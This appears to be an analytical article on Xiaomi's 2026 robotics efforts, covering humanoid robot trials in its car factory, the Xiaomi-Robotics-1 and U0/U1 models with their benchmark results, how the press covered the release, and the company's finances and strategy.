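The robots' first job was to take self-tapping nuts, which cut their own thread, from an automatic feeder and place them in a fixture for tightening, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) reports that they loaded both sides correctly in 90.2% of attempts over three hours and kept to a 76-second cycle time.

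A finished car leaves the production line every 76 seconds, so each station has that long to do its work. A robot that took 80 seconds would hold up the whole line, however reliable it was.

If the robots did one job per car, they did about 142 jobs in three hours and failed at 14, or one every 13 minutes. A worker must stay nearby to fix each failure before the next car arrives, so the factory saves little labour. In TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026), Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, describes the two robots as "more like the interns" than workers with an official job. According to the same article, Xiaomi had not disclosed how often operators stepped in or whether the 90% success rate included partly completed work.

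On 14 July Xiaomi reported that the success rate for nuts had risen to 98%. That was one percentage point below the rate for human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The robots had also learned to sort side covers for the cars' centre consoles and to fold boxes for reuse, each with 90% success.

The covers are harder to handle than nuts because they are large, irregular and flexible. Xin Wenhui (2026), in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* ("Xiaomi's robots present their four-month internship report"), describes how the robot takes a particular cover from a box and slots it into a rack. If the cover jams, the robot senses the resistance, changes its angle slightly and tries again. To reach a distant cover, it holds the edge of the box while leaning forward. Xin's article is promotional in tone and claims that only Xiaomi has matched the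 American company Figure, whose Figure 03 robot had sorted parts at a BMW plant two weeks earlier, but its evidence is Xiaomi's own uncut 15-minute video.

At 98%, the robots would fail about once an hour, or eight times in an eight-hour shift, compared with four times for a worker at 99%. Xiaomi would need roughly 1,200 attempts by each to show that this one-point gap is real. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that the company did not report the number of parts, the cycle time, the uptime or the level of autonomy. Workers at 99% would fail at 100 of the 10,000 tasks in Lei's standard. But a worker usually notices a dropped nut and picks it up, so the robots' ability to recover from errors may matter as much as their error rate. Parolari (2026) points out in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* that the 98%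 applies to a single task and that people still had to intervene.

In November Xiaomi reported the robots' first eight-hour shift, at the cover-sorting station. According to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026), they met the production requirements for the full day and corrected their own errors. *Xiaomi khoe robot hình người đã có thể làm việc* (Long Văn, 2026) identifies them as two CyberOne 02 robots.

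| Report | Task | Length of run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | loading nuts on both sides | 3 hours | 90.2% |
| July | loading nuts on both sides | not given | 98% |
| July | sorting console covers | 15-minute video | 90% |
| July | folding boxes | not given | 90% |
| November | sorting console covers | 8 hours | not given |

The November run is the best evidence of endurance, but without a success rate it doesn't show whether the robots had improved on July's 90%. They could have met the day's requirements despite many failures if they retried quickly or people helped. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) reports doubts about how much of the work in the video was autonomous. Xiaomi has not published a log of every human intervention, which would settle the question.

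It is also unclear how much of the success is due to Xiaomi-Robotics-0. In March the robots also used TacRefineNet, a second Xiaomi model that adjusts the grip by touch. The published version of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 does not take touch data as input and was not trained with reinforcement learning, so anyone who downloads it gets only part of the factory system. The reports from July and November do not specify which model controlled the robots.

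Google DeepMind announced a similar trial on 10 November. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, it reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Xiaomi's rate for nuts was higher, at 98%, but loading one kind of small, rigid part from a feeder is a different task from packing car parts. Xiaomi's cover sorting is more similar, and its last published success rate was 90%, but the companies still used different parts and may have defined success differently. Both trials show humanoids doing useful work on a real production line, but the results don't establish which company is ahead.

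### A hundred thousand hours of UMI data

Xiaomi presented the successor model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, two days after the July factory report. The new model keeps the first model's basic design but differs mainly in its data. Xiaomi pre-trained it on more than 100,000 hours of UMI data, which people recorded with hand-held grippers in over 1,700 settings, including homes, shops, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces.

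A model can learn to follow language from such recordings only if they come with text. At this scale, Xiaomi could not pay people to mark the start and end of every task and describe it, so its software cut the recordings into segments of equal length, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B described how the grippers and objects changed within each one. Labelling the whole collection took about two weeks, a rate of roughly 300 hours of recordings per hour.

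These descriptions are more specific than ordinary instructions. "Tidy the shoes" could apply to hundreds of segments with quite different movements, while a description such as "the gripper lifts the left shoe from the floor and holds it above the shelf" fits far fewer. During pre-training, the model learns to produce the movement that leads from the current scene to the one described.

A person would not normally talk to a robot like that, and a hand-held gripper has no joints, wheels or waist. Post-training therefore has to teach the model both to follow ordinary commands and to control a complete robot. For this, Xiaomi used about 10,000 hours of data:

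- over 7,200 hours from its own two-armed and wheeled robots, mostly doing household tasks
- over 1,000 hours of UMI data that people had divided into tasks and labelled with instructions
- public robot recordings, including DROID.

To make recordings from different bodies comparable, Xiaomi expresses each arm movement relative to the gripper's current position:

aᵢ = T⁻¹ · T̂ᵢ

Here T is the gripper's current position and orientation, T̂ᵢ is where it should be i time steps later, and aᵢ is the movement the model learns. Moving 10 cm forward gives the same aᵢ for a person's hand, a short robot arm and a long one. The output has separate entries for wheel and waist movements, and training ignores these entries for recordings that lack such movements.

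Xiaomi also simplified the training. For the first model, it trained the VLM on several proposals at once, froze it, and only then trained the DiT. The new model learns everything together, with the loss

L = L_flow + L_proposals + 0.1 · L_text

The three terms cover the DiT's movements, the VLM's proposed movements and the VLM's text answers. One in ten samples comes from image-and-text data.

In joint training, the DiT's movements got worse when it could attend to the tokens from which the VLM made its proposals. Xiaomi suspects that the DiT copied the proposals instead of using the images and the instruction, much as the first model could copy its action prefix. Xiaomi again solved the problem by restricting attention, so the DiT now attends only to the VLM's tokens for the images and the instruction.

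### Is more data better than a bigger model?

Xiaomi tested the effects of model size and amount of data using about 20,000 hours of UMI data, a fifth of the full collection, because it lacked the computing resources for more. It trained a 5.1-billion-parameter model on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of this subset, and models of two other sizes on the whole subset. It then measured how far each model's predicted movements were from those in recordings kept out of training.

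More data reduced this error considerably. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the error fell and then rose, a sign that the model had begun to memorise its training data. Larger models also helped, but less. Xiaomi concluded that data were the main bottleneck, and The Decoder headlined its article *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*.

The tests on real robots support it less clearly. After post-training, the robots stored shoes, packed bags, organised tables and tidied sofas. The training data included these tasks, but not the rooms or the particular objects.

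| Model size | UMI data in pre-training | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion | none | 26% |
| 5.1 billion | 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 5.1 billion | 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 5.1 billion | 20,000 hours | 75% |
| 2.6 billion | 20,000 hours | 61% |
| 10.5 billion | 20,000 hours | 79% |

The first 2,500 hours of data made the largest difference, doubling the success rate. After that, eight times as much data added 22 percentage points, or about seven for each doubling of the data. Four times as many parameters added 18 points, or nine for each doubling of model size, so per doubling, a larger model helped at least as much as more data.

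At the top of the range the order reverses. The last doubling of data added six points, while the last doubling of model size added four. But gaps this small could be due to chance. Xiaomi does not give the number of trials, though the success rates for shoe storage at the three model sizes (58%, 75% and 92%) match 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12.

Xiaomi reports no sign that the gains are levelling off. That is true per doubling, but each doubling requires twice as many additional hours as the last. If every further doubling added six points, 100,000 hours would bring the success rate to about 89%. Xiaomi published no such comparison for the full collection, so it is unclear whether the last 80,000 hours were worth recording.

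The experiment also helps to explain the first model's weaknesses, which probably came from a lack of varied data rather than from its size. The 5.1-billion-parameter model, only slightly larger than Xiaomi-Robotics-0, memorised its data even with 5,000 hours of varied recordings. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had less than half as much robot data, and much of it showed only Lego and towels. The comparison is inexact, because a model can learn things from an hour on a real robot that it cannot learn from an hour with a hand-held gripper.

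### New tasks from nine hours of demonstrations

Xiaomi tested how many demonstrations the model needs to learn a new job, using four tasks that were not in the company's own robot data: packing a phone, refilling a printer with paper, loading laundry into a washing machine and packing a box. It trained each model on an average of 9 hours of demonstrations per task, then on an average of 36, and ran ten trials of each task. The table shows the success rates.

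| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 9 hours | π0.5, 9 hours | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Printer refilling | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Laundry loading | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Box packing | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

With the smaller amount of data, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16. The gap of 35 percentage points is well above the 21 or so that chance might produce. Results for individual tasks are much less reliable. With four times the data, Xiaomi's model succeeded at refilling the printer one fewer time, which is too small a difference to show that it got worse.

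π0.5 was at a disadvantage, because Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had already trained on thousands of hours from Xiaomi's own robots. The tasks were new to both models, but the arms and cameras were probably familiar only to Xiaomi's. That is a real benefit for Xiaomi, which can keep using the same robots, but a laboratory with different ones may not see such a large lead.

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 was also tested, and with the smaller data set it never completed the laundry task, though using a washing machine is hard for a model developed on a fixed pair of arms. The newer model still uses the older one's training method for moving without pauses.

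### Kitchens, RoboDojo and an apartment

RoboCasa365 simulates household tasks in more than 2,500 kitchens. It tests models on 18 simple tasks and 32 that combine several skills, half of which the model has not seen in training. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 57.4% of trials, compared with 46.6% for the previous leader, ABot-M0.6, and 16.9% for π0.5. The introduction to Xiaomi's technical report gives 57.6%, but this is evidently a slip, since the abstract, the results table and the Xiaomi project page all give 57.4%. That is also the average of the published scores weighted by the number of tasks.

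The gain comes almost entirely from the harder tasks. On the simple ones, Xiaomi's model scored 80.2%, about the same as ABot-M0.6 at 79.4%. On the unfamiliar combinations, it succeeded in 32.1% of trials, while no other model exceeded 14.9%. This kind of improvement is more valuable because a robot in a real kitchen will often meet combinations that nobody demonstrated.

On RoboDojo, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 13.9% of simulated trials, up from 4.2% for the first model. The success rate rose from 5.6% to 17.0% on tasks in changed scenes and from 6.9% to 23.7% on tasks with many steps, two of the first model's clearest weaknesses.

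Memory improved less, from 3.7% to 6.6%, because the new model still received no earlier images in this test. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which is designed to remember, reached 12.1%. On instructions that were not in the training data, Xiaomi's model succeeded in only 3.6% of trials. More recordings have made it better at many things, but human operators are still far ahead.

Gasgoo reported in November that Xiaomi had also begun a home pilot of a system built on Xiaomi-Robotics-1, in the Xiaomi Youth Apartments. The system works through chains of tasks that last more than 30 minutes and cover three rooms, with over 50 different tasks in all. The report gives no success rate, which matters a great deal for long chains. A robot that succeeds at each task 98% of the time and cannot recover from a failure would complete 50 in a row only 36% of the time.

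### Generating new scenes from old demonstrations

Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, which Xiaomi presented on 15 July, changes the setting in existing recordings of robot tasks but does not control a robot. A robot that has learned to fold towels on a white table under office lights may fail on a patterned tablecloth at dusk, and recording the task again in every possible setting would be expensive. TechNode's *Xiaomi introduces Xiaomi-Robotics-U0 for embodied AI and robot generation* (2026) describes a model with 38 billion parameters that can also generate new scenes, edit ordinary images and produce videos of robots at work.

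Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, explain how it alters a demonstration:

1. Another program estimates a depth map for each camera image, which records how far away every point is.
2. A VLM writes alternative descriptions of the background, the work surface and the lighting, 1,000 for each.
3. U0 receives the depth maps and a random combination of descriptions, and generates new images from all cameras.
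4. The new images replace the old ones in the demonstration, while the recorded movements stay the same.

The depth maps keep the towel and the grippers in the same places, so the original movements still fit. All the cameras must also show the same new scene. People preferred U0's altered scenes to those of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in about 80% of comparisons. GPT-Image-2's pictures were attractive, but objects in them changed shape or position from one camera to the next.

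Li and colleagues trained two versions of π0.5 on three tasks to see whether such images help a robot. One used about 40 hours of real demonstrations per task, and the other added about 40 hours of altered copies. The team tested both in familiar conditions and with new tablecloths and difficult lighting, including coloured light and moving patterns like those of a disco ball. Xiaomi's *Unified Embodied Synthesis with World Foundation Models* gives the results for each task.

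| Task | Familiar, real data only | Familiar, with altered copies | Changed, real data only | Changed, with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing earphones | 76.4% | 81.9% | 30.6% | 54.2% |
| Folding a towel | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 73.3% |
| Packing a box | 66.7% | 64.4% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| Average | 81.0% | 82.1% | 36.9% | 63.2% |

The rise from 36.9% to 63.2% is in average task progress, although the paper's abstract calls it a gain in success rate. A robot that completes four of a task's eight stages scores 50%, so the share of complete successes may be much lower. Each single-task figure also comes from only nine trials.

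Even so, performance on all three tasks improved in the changed conditions and hardly changed in familiar ones. This is consistent with the altered images having taught the model to ignore the tablecloth and the light. The model still made some mistakes, such as trying to grasp a projected spot of light. The experiment didn't test simpler methods, such as randomly changing the colours and brightness of the original images, so it doesn't show that a model of this size is necessary.

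Generating the images also takes computing time. Li and colleagues cut the time for one large image from 451 to 5.4 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. If three cameras each supplied one image per second, for example, 40 hours of recordings would contain 432,000 images. One card would need about 27 days at that speed, though several cards could share the work.

Xiaomi hopes to go further and generate entire demonstrations. U0 ranked first among more than 100 models on WorldArena, a test of generated robot videos, with 73.64 points against 73.06 for the runner-up. But it scored lowest of the top five on trajectory accuracy, which is worrying because a robot that learns from a video needs the movement to be right. The experiment with π0.5 changed only the appearance of real demonstrations and did not test generated ones. U0 can therefore make a recording useful in more places, but it has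 not yet been shown to remove the need for people to record demonstrations.

Xiaomi (2026) released U0's weights and the code for running it in July. Its successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-U1, followed on 2 December. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi opens robotics model that edits training scenes across multiple cameras* (2026), U1 has 34 billion parameters and also comes with training code, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It can add, remove, replace or move objects in response to written instructions and keeps the changes consistent across the head and wrist cameras. Li and colleagues had named direct editing of camera images as a goal because errors in the depth maps sometimes caused visible faults in U0's images.

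In Xiaomi's tests, demonstrations edited with U1 raised a robot's average success rate in unfamiliar surroundings from 11.1% to 82.2%. The five tasks included packing fruit, shelving books and charging earbuds. The percentages would fit 5 and 37 successes in 45 trials, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. Without the edited demonstrations, the robot failed almost nine times in ten once its surroundings changed. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the same weakness in RoboDojo, but Xiaomi has not published a test of whether U0 or U1 would fix it.

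## How did the press read the release, and has that reading held up?

Most outlets that covered Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in February 2026 treated it as technology news, explaining how the model worked and repeating Xiaomi's benchmark results. Talk of a larger plan came mainly from an investor commentary and, in March, from reports about the robots in Xiaomi's car factory.

### What the outlets claimed

Gizmochina and GizChina both described the release as Xiaomi's move into a new field. Gizmochina introduced Xiaomi as a maker of phones and smart home products that now wanted "a place in robotics research too". GizChina wrote that Xiaomi was entering advanced robotics research, and that its model drastically lowered the barriers for others because it could run on a consumer graphics card.

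Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi announces its first open source robot model* contrasted Xiaomi with the many companies that keep their robot software secret, and said the model was designed to "standardize physical intelligence". Gasgoo, which covers the car industry, focused on the model's fix for pauses, a problem it called a common pain point. Stuff joked about the training data, hoping that its readers' humanoid robots urgently needed to take apart Lego or fold towels, and predicted that these skills would transfer to other tasks "eventually".

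*Changing Lanes to Overtake*, an article on the investment platform Longport, made the boldest claims. It credited Lei Jun with a "grand strategy" and compared the release to Android, Google's free phone software, which many manufacturers adopted.

| Outlet | Date | Emphasis | Uses "physical intelligence"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMT8 Press | 12 February | Lei's announcement and his invitation to engineers | no |
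| Notebookcheck | 12 February | openness and smooth movement | yes |
| Stuff | 13 February | free download, narrow training data | no |
| Gizmochina | undated | a phone maker moves into robotics | yes |
| GizChina | undated | a phone maker moves into robotics | no |
| Gasgoo | undated | the two networks and the cure for pauses | no |
| Longport | undated | a plan to dominate robotics | no |

None of these outlets quoted an outside researcher or tried the model. Several listed the same technical features in nearly the same order, which suggests they were paraphrasing the same announcement, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm Xiaomi's results. Gizmochina hedged with "reportedly" and "at least in theory", while GizChina considered the model's performance already validated.

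The press got some details wrong. Notebookcheck reported 200 million timesteps as 200 million "distinct robot movements". At 30 timesteps per second, flinging a towel for one second would count as 30 movements. Notebookcheck also illustrated its article with CyberOne, although Xiaomi had tested the model on a pair of robot arms.

Coverage that described Xiaomi as a newcomer to robotics got the date of its entry wrong, since the company had sold a robot dog in 2021. It also overlooked the car business, the most relevant part of the company, where the robots were at work in the factory less than three weeks after the release. Gizmochina mentioned only "the occasional electric vehicle update", but cars brought in 103.3 billion yuan in 2025, or 23% of Xiaomi's revenue.

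Stuff's joke has aged better. In RoboDojo, the model's skill at taking apart Lego did not transfer even to another robot.

### Where "physical intelligence" came from

Gizmochina attributed the phrase to Xiaomi, and Notebookcheck used it on the day of the release. Xiaomi's English project page doesn't contain it, so both outlets probably took it from the company's Chinese announcement. The other four news outlets in the table wrote "embodied intelligence" or just described a robot model. The phrase appeared less often in the coverage than the technical details did.

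Xiaomi itself used the term "physical intelligence" more prominently a month later. In its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, published in March 2026, the company told investors that it kept "exploring the frontier of physical intelligence" and that the model had shown "generalized physical intelligence" on a real robot. The chairman's letter to shareholders in Xiaomi's *2025 Annual Report* repeats both statements.

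The word "generalized" is hard to justify because Xiaomi had tested the real robot only on handling Lego and towels, the two tasks for which it had recorded hundreds of hours of demonstrations.

By August, nearly the same sentence in Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) referred to the frontier of "embodied intelligence" instead of "physical intelligence". The change may only reflect a translator's choice, because Xiaomi had already used both terms in one paragraph in March, but it suggests that "physical intelligence" was never the name of a separate programme.

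Xiaomi's project page did not mention a standard, although Notebookcheck implied one by using the word "standardize." A standard would let different robots use the same model or exchange skills without extra work. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has to be adapted to each new robot, and other developers have not agreed to use its format for movements.

### Was it an Android for robots?

Notebookcheck was right that some companies keep their robot models private. Google never released RT-2, for example. But π0.5, OpenVLA and several Chinese models were already public, so openness didn't set Xiaomi apart. The robot maker Unitree links to data sets as well as models on the page for *UnifoLM-VLA-0*, while Xiaomi did not release its own recordings with the model.

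Xiaomi has, however, continued to open its robotics work since the February release. It published the training code in April and opened Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in August, as TechNode reported.

Longport claimed that Xiaomi was defining the "underlying protocol" for robots everywhere and would become the foundation that other developers build on. Android became such a foundation because its apps run on phones from many manufacturers, but a folding skill trained on one robot with Xiaomi's model does not simply run on another. Early use was also modest, judging by the download counts on Xiaomi's Hugging Face page. Alibaba has a stronger claim to supplying a common foundation for China's robot models, since Xiaomi and most of its rivals built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

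Longport's other main argument was that Xiaomi has an advantage in data. Its robots would supposedly work among phones, cars and appliances that are already connected, so a robot could use a robotic vacuum cleaner's maps or control the air conditioning. Xiaomi does have a large network of devices. By its own count, 1.16 billion were connected in June 2026, not including phones and tablets, and 24.6 million people had connected at least five.

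But a vacuum cleaner's map can help a robot find the kitchen without teaching it to pick up a cup. Air conditioners and televisions don't record hands or grippers at work, so Xiaomi still needed people to make those recordings for its next model. The appliances may still be useful once a robot can work reliably in a home, because it could operate the lights or the washing machine over the network.

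Longport also attributed the model's handling of cloth and bricks partly to force feedback, which the published model does not receive. Longport may have confused the model with TacRefineNet, the touch model that Xiaomi released the same month.

### What Xiaomi's accounts show

A new business should eventually appear in a company's revenue. The table shows Xiaomi's revenue by source, in billions of yuan. The third-quarter figures come from two Chinese reports, Yang Hui's *1072亿元，小米集团最新“成绩单”出炉！* (2026) ("107.2 billion yuan: Xiaomi's latest report card is out") and Yang Jingli's *小米Q3财报出炉* (2026) ("Xiaomi's Q3 results are out"). The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

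| Source of revenue | 2025 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 186.4 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| Appliances and other connected devices | 123.2 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Internet services | 37.4 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Other business related to phones and devices | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Cars | 103.3 | 23.9 | 23.9, including the row below |
| AI and other new businesses | 2.8 | 1.0 | included above |
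| Total | 457.3 | 108.9 | 107.2 |

Xiaomi does not report robot revenue separately. Any sales of robots or robot software would most naturally belong under AI and other new businesses, which also includes income from the MiMo language models. That whole category brought in 1.0 billion yuan in the second quarter, or 0.9% of total revenue, so robots would have made up less than that.

Xiaomi's accounts do not yet show that the model has moved the company beyond its existing business, but they are a weak test after nine months. A robot that loads nuts in Xiaomi's own car factory would reduce production costs without bringing in revenue, and the savings from a few robots would be too small to notice.

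Xiaomi's research spending is a better measure of its intent. The company spent 33.1 billion yuan on research and development in 2025 and expects to spend more than 200 billion from 2026 to 2030, almost twice the 105.5 billion it spent in the previous five years. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent 9.2 billion, 18.9% more than a year earlier.

The third quarter put this commitment under pressure. Net profit fell 68%, to 3.9 billion yuan, mainly because of expensive memory chips and stronger competition, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi's Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026). Xiaomi again spent 9.2 billion on research, more than twice its profit but only 2% more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months it spent 27.4 billion. At that rate it would spend about 36.6 billion in the full year, and would have to average almost 41 billion a year over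 the next four years to reach its target.

These amounts cover everything from phone cameras to car batteries. Yang Jingli reports that AI accounted for over 30% of research spending in the first nine months, or at least 8.2 billion yuan. Xiaomi can afford a serious robot programme, but it does not disclose how much of the AI spending went to robots, so these figures don't show whether it has one.

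### Lei Jun's five-year forecast

Lei's forecast about humanoid robots predates the model. In late November 2025 he told Beijing Daily that such robots would work in Xiaomi's factories on a large scale within five years. TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots to be deployed across its factories* (2025) adds that he planned to bring them into homes later and said this could open a new market worth a trillion yuan. That is more than twice Xiaomi's 2025 revenue, but Lei was describing a market that many companies would share.

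Gizmochina's *Humanoid robots will enter Xiaomi factories at scale within five years* (2025) covered the interview under a subheading stating that robots would soon outnumber workers. This claim goes well beyond the large-scale deployment TechNode reported.

Lei gave the inspection of large die-cast car parts as an example of what AI can do in a factory. An X-ray machine combined with an AI vision model checks a part in two seconds, ten times faster than a person and more than five times as accurately. The machine is fixed in place and does a single job, so the example supports Lei's belief in AI for factories more than his belief in humanoids, which have to compete with specialised machines as well as with people.

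Lei repeated the forecast in March 2026, when he announced the factory trial. Ma (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots start 'internship' at auto plant*, reports that he expected "large numbers" of humanoids within "the next five years" and admitted that the robots might still look clumsy. Later that month, Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, gave the same timeframe on a call with investors. According to the headline of GMT8 Press' *Xiaomi's Lu Weibing* (2026), he predicted that Xiaomi's factories could mass-produce humanoids by then. Making robots for sale would be a different business from using them to build cars, but the headline may be a loose translation, since Lei had spoken only of using them.

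The forecast is hard to test. The five years end in November 2030 if counted from the Beijing Daily interview, or in March 2031 if counted from Lei's March post, and neither statement includes a number of robots. "Large numbers" might mean a hundred humanoids in one car factory or thousands across several. Success at a few workstations in 2026 is compatible with either outcome.

The March news also changed the coverage. Monika wrote in Gasgoo's *Xiaomi's humanoid robots go into operations on auto factory floors* that the plan signalled a long-term commitment, a reading absent from Gasgoo's February article. eWEEK's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* (2026) observed that Xiaomi was finally discussing humanoids as factory managers do, in terms of cycle times and repeated tasks, rather than as a "sci-fi mascot". Both outlets were responding to a robot at work, which is better evidence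 of a strategy than published model weights.

### A strategy, or a research release and a recruiting notice?

Much of what Xiaomi did during the year supports the strategic reading. Lei had announced the factory goal before the model existed. In its March results, Xiaomi called the trial the "first step toward the scaled adoption" of such robots in making cars. It then moved on to more workstations and a larger model.

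In November Lu described embodied AI and AI chips to investors as "hardcore technology", according to ITBear's *小米集团 Xiaomi Corporation 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026) ("Xiaomi's third-quarter 2026 earnings call transcript"). Yang Hui reports that Lu considered factory lines the most practical place to start and thought the robot industry might one day be larger than the car industry. Lu also said that high memory prices had not changed Xiaomi's plans to invest more in AI, chips and robots. He said this after a quarter he called the hardest for the smartphone industry in his career, when he could easily have played down a project without revenue.

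The connection to "Human × Car × Home", Xiaomi's strategy of linking its phones, cars and household devices, took longer to appear. Xiaomi's overview of its March results discussed a phone assistant and a smart home system under that heading, but described the robot model separately, as exploration. The August results have a similar structure. In November Lu said that Xiaomi would gradually bring its work on AI, chips and robots into the "Human × Car × Home" businesses. Longport had therefore anticipated the company's direction, but it presented the connection as complete, and Xiaomi was still only promising it months later.

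The February release looks much more like research. Xiaomi's project page covers the data, the training method and the test results, and ends with a citation for other researchers to copy. It mentions no product, customer, price or factory. Pater, who sells a service meant to fill the model's gaps, calls it "research-grade", and nothing on Xiaomi's page contradicts that. The recruiting notice was Lei's invitation to join the robotics team.

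It is unclear how well the recruiting worked. Xiaomi's research staff fell from a record 25,457 at the end of 2025 to 23,185 at the end of September 2026. The robotics team may have grown while other teams shrank, but Xiaomi does not publish its size.

The factory plan explains why Xiaomi would build a robot model, but not why it would publish one, since its robots could load nuts just as well with unpublished software. Recruiting, reputation and free testing by outsiders are better explanations for publishing. Longport treated the publication itself as the strategic move, which is the least supported part of its argument.

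Lu's plans for robots also help explain why Xiaomi gave up little by releasing the model openly. According to Yang Hui, he named three priorities: the robot's body, the data and the model. In February Xiaomi gave away only the model, so a competitor would still have needed the other two, as well as a factory where robot failures would be tolerated.
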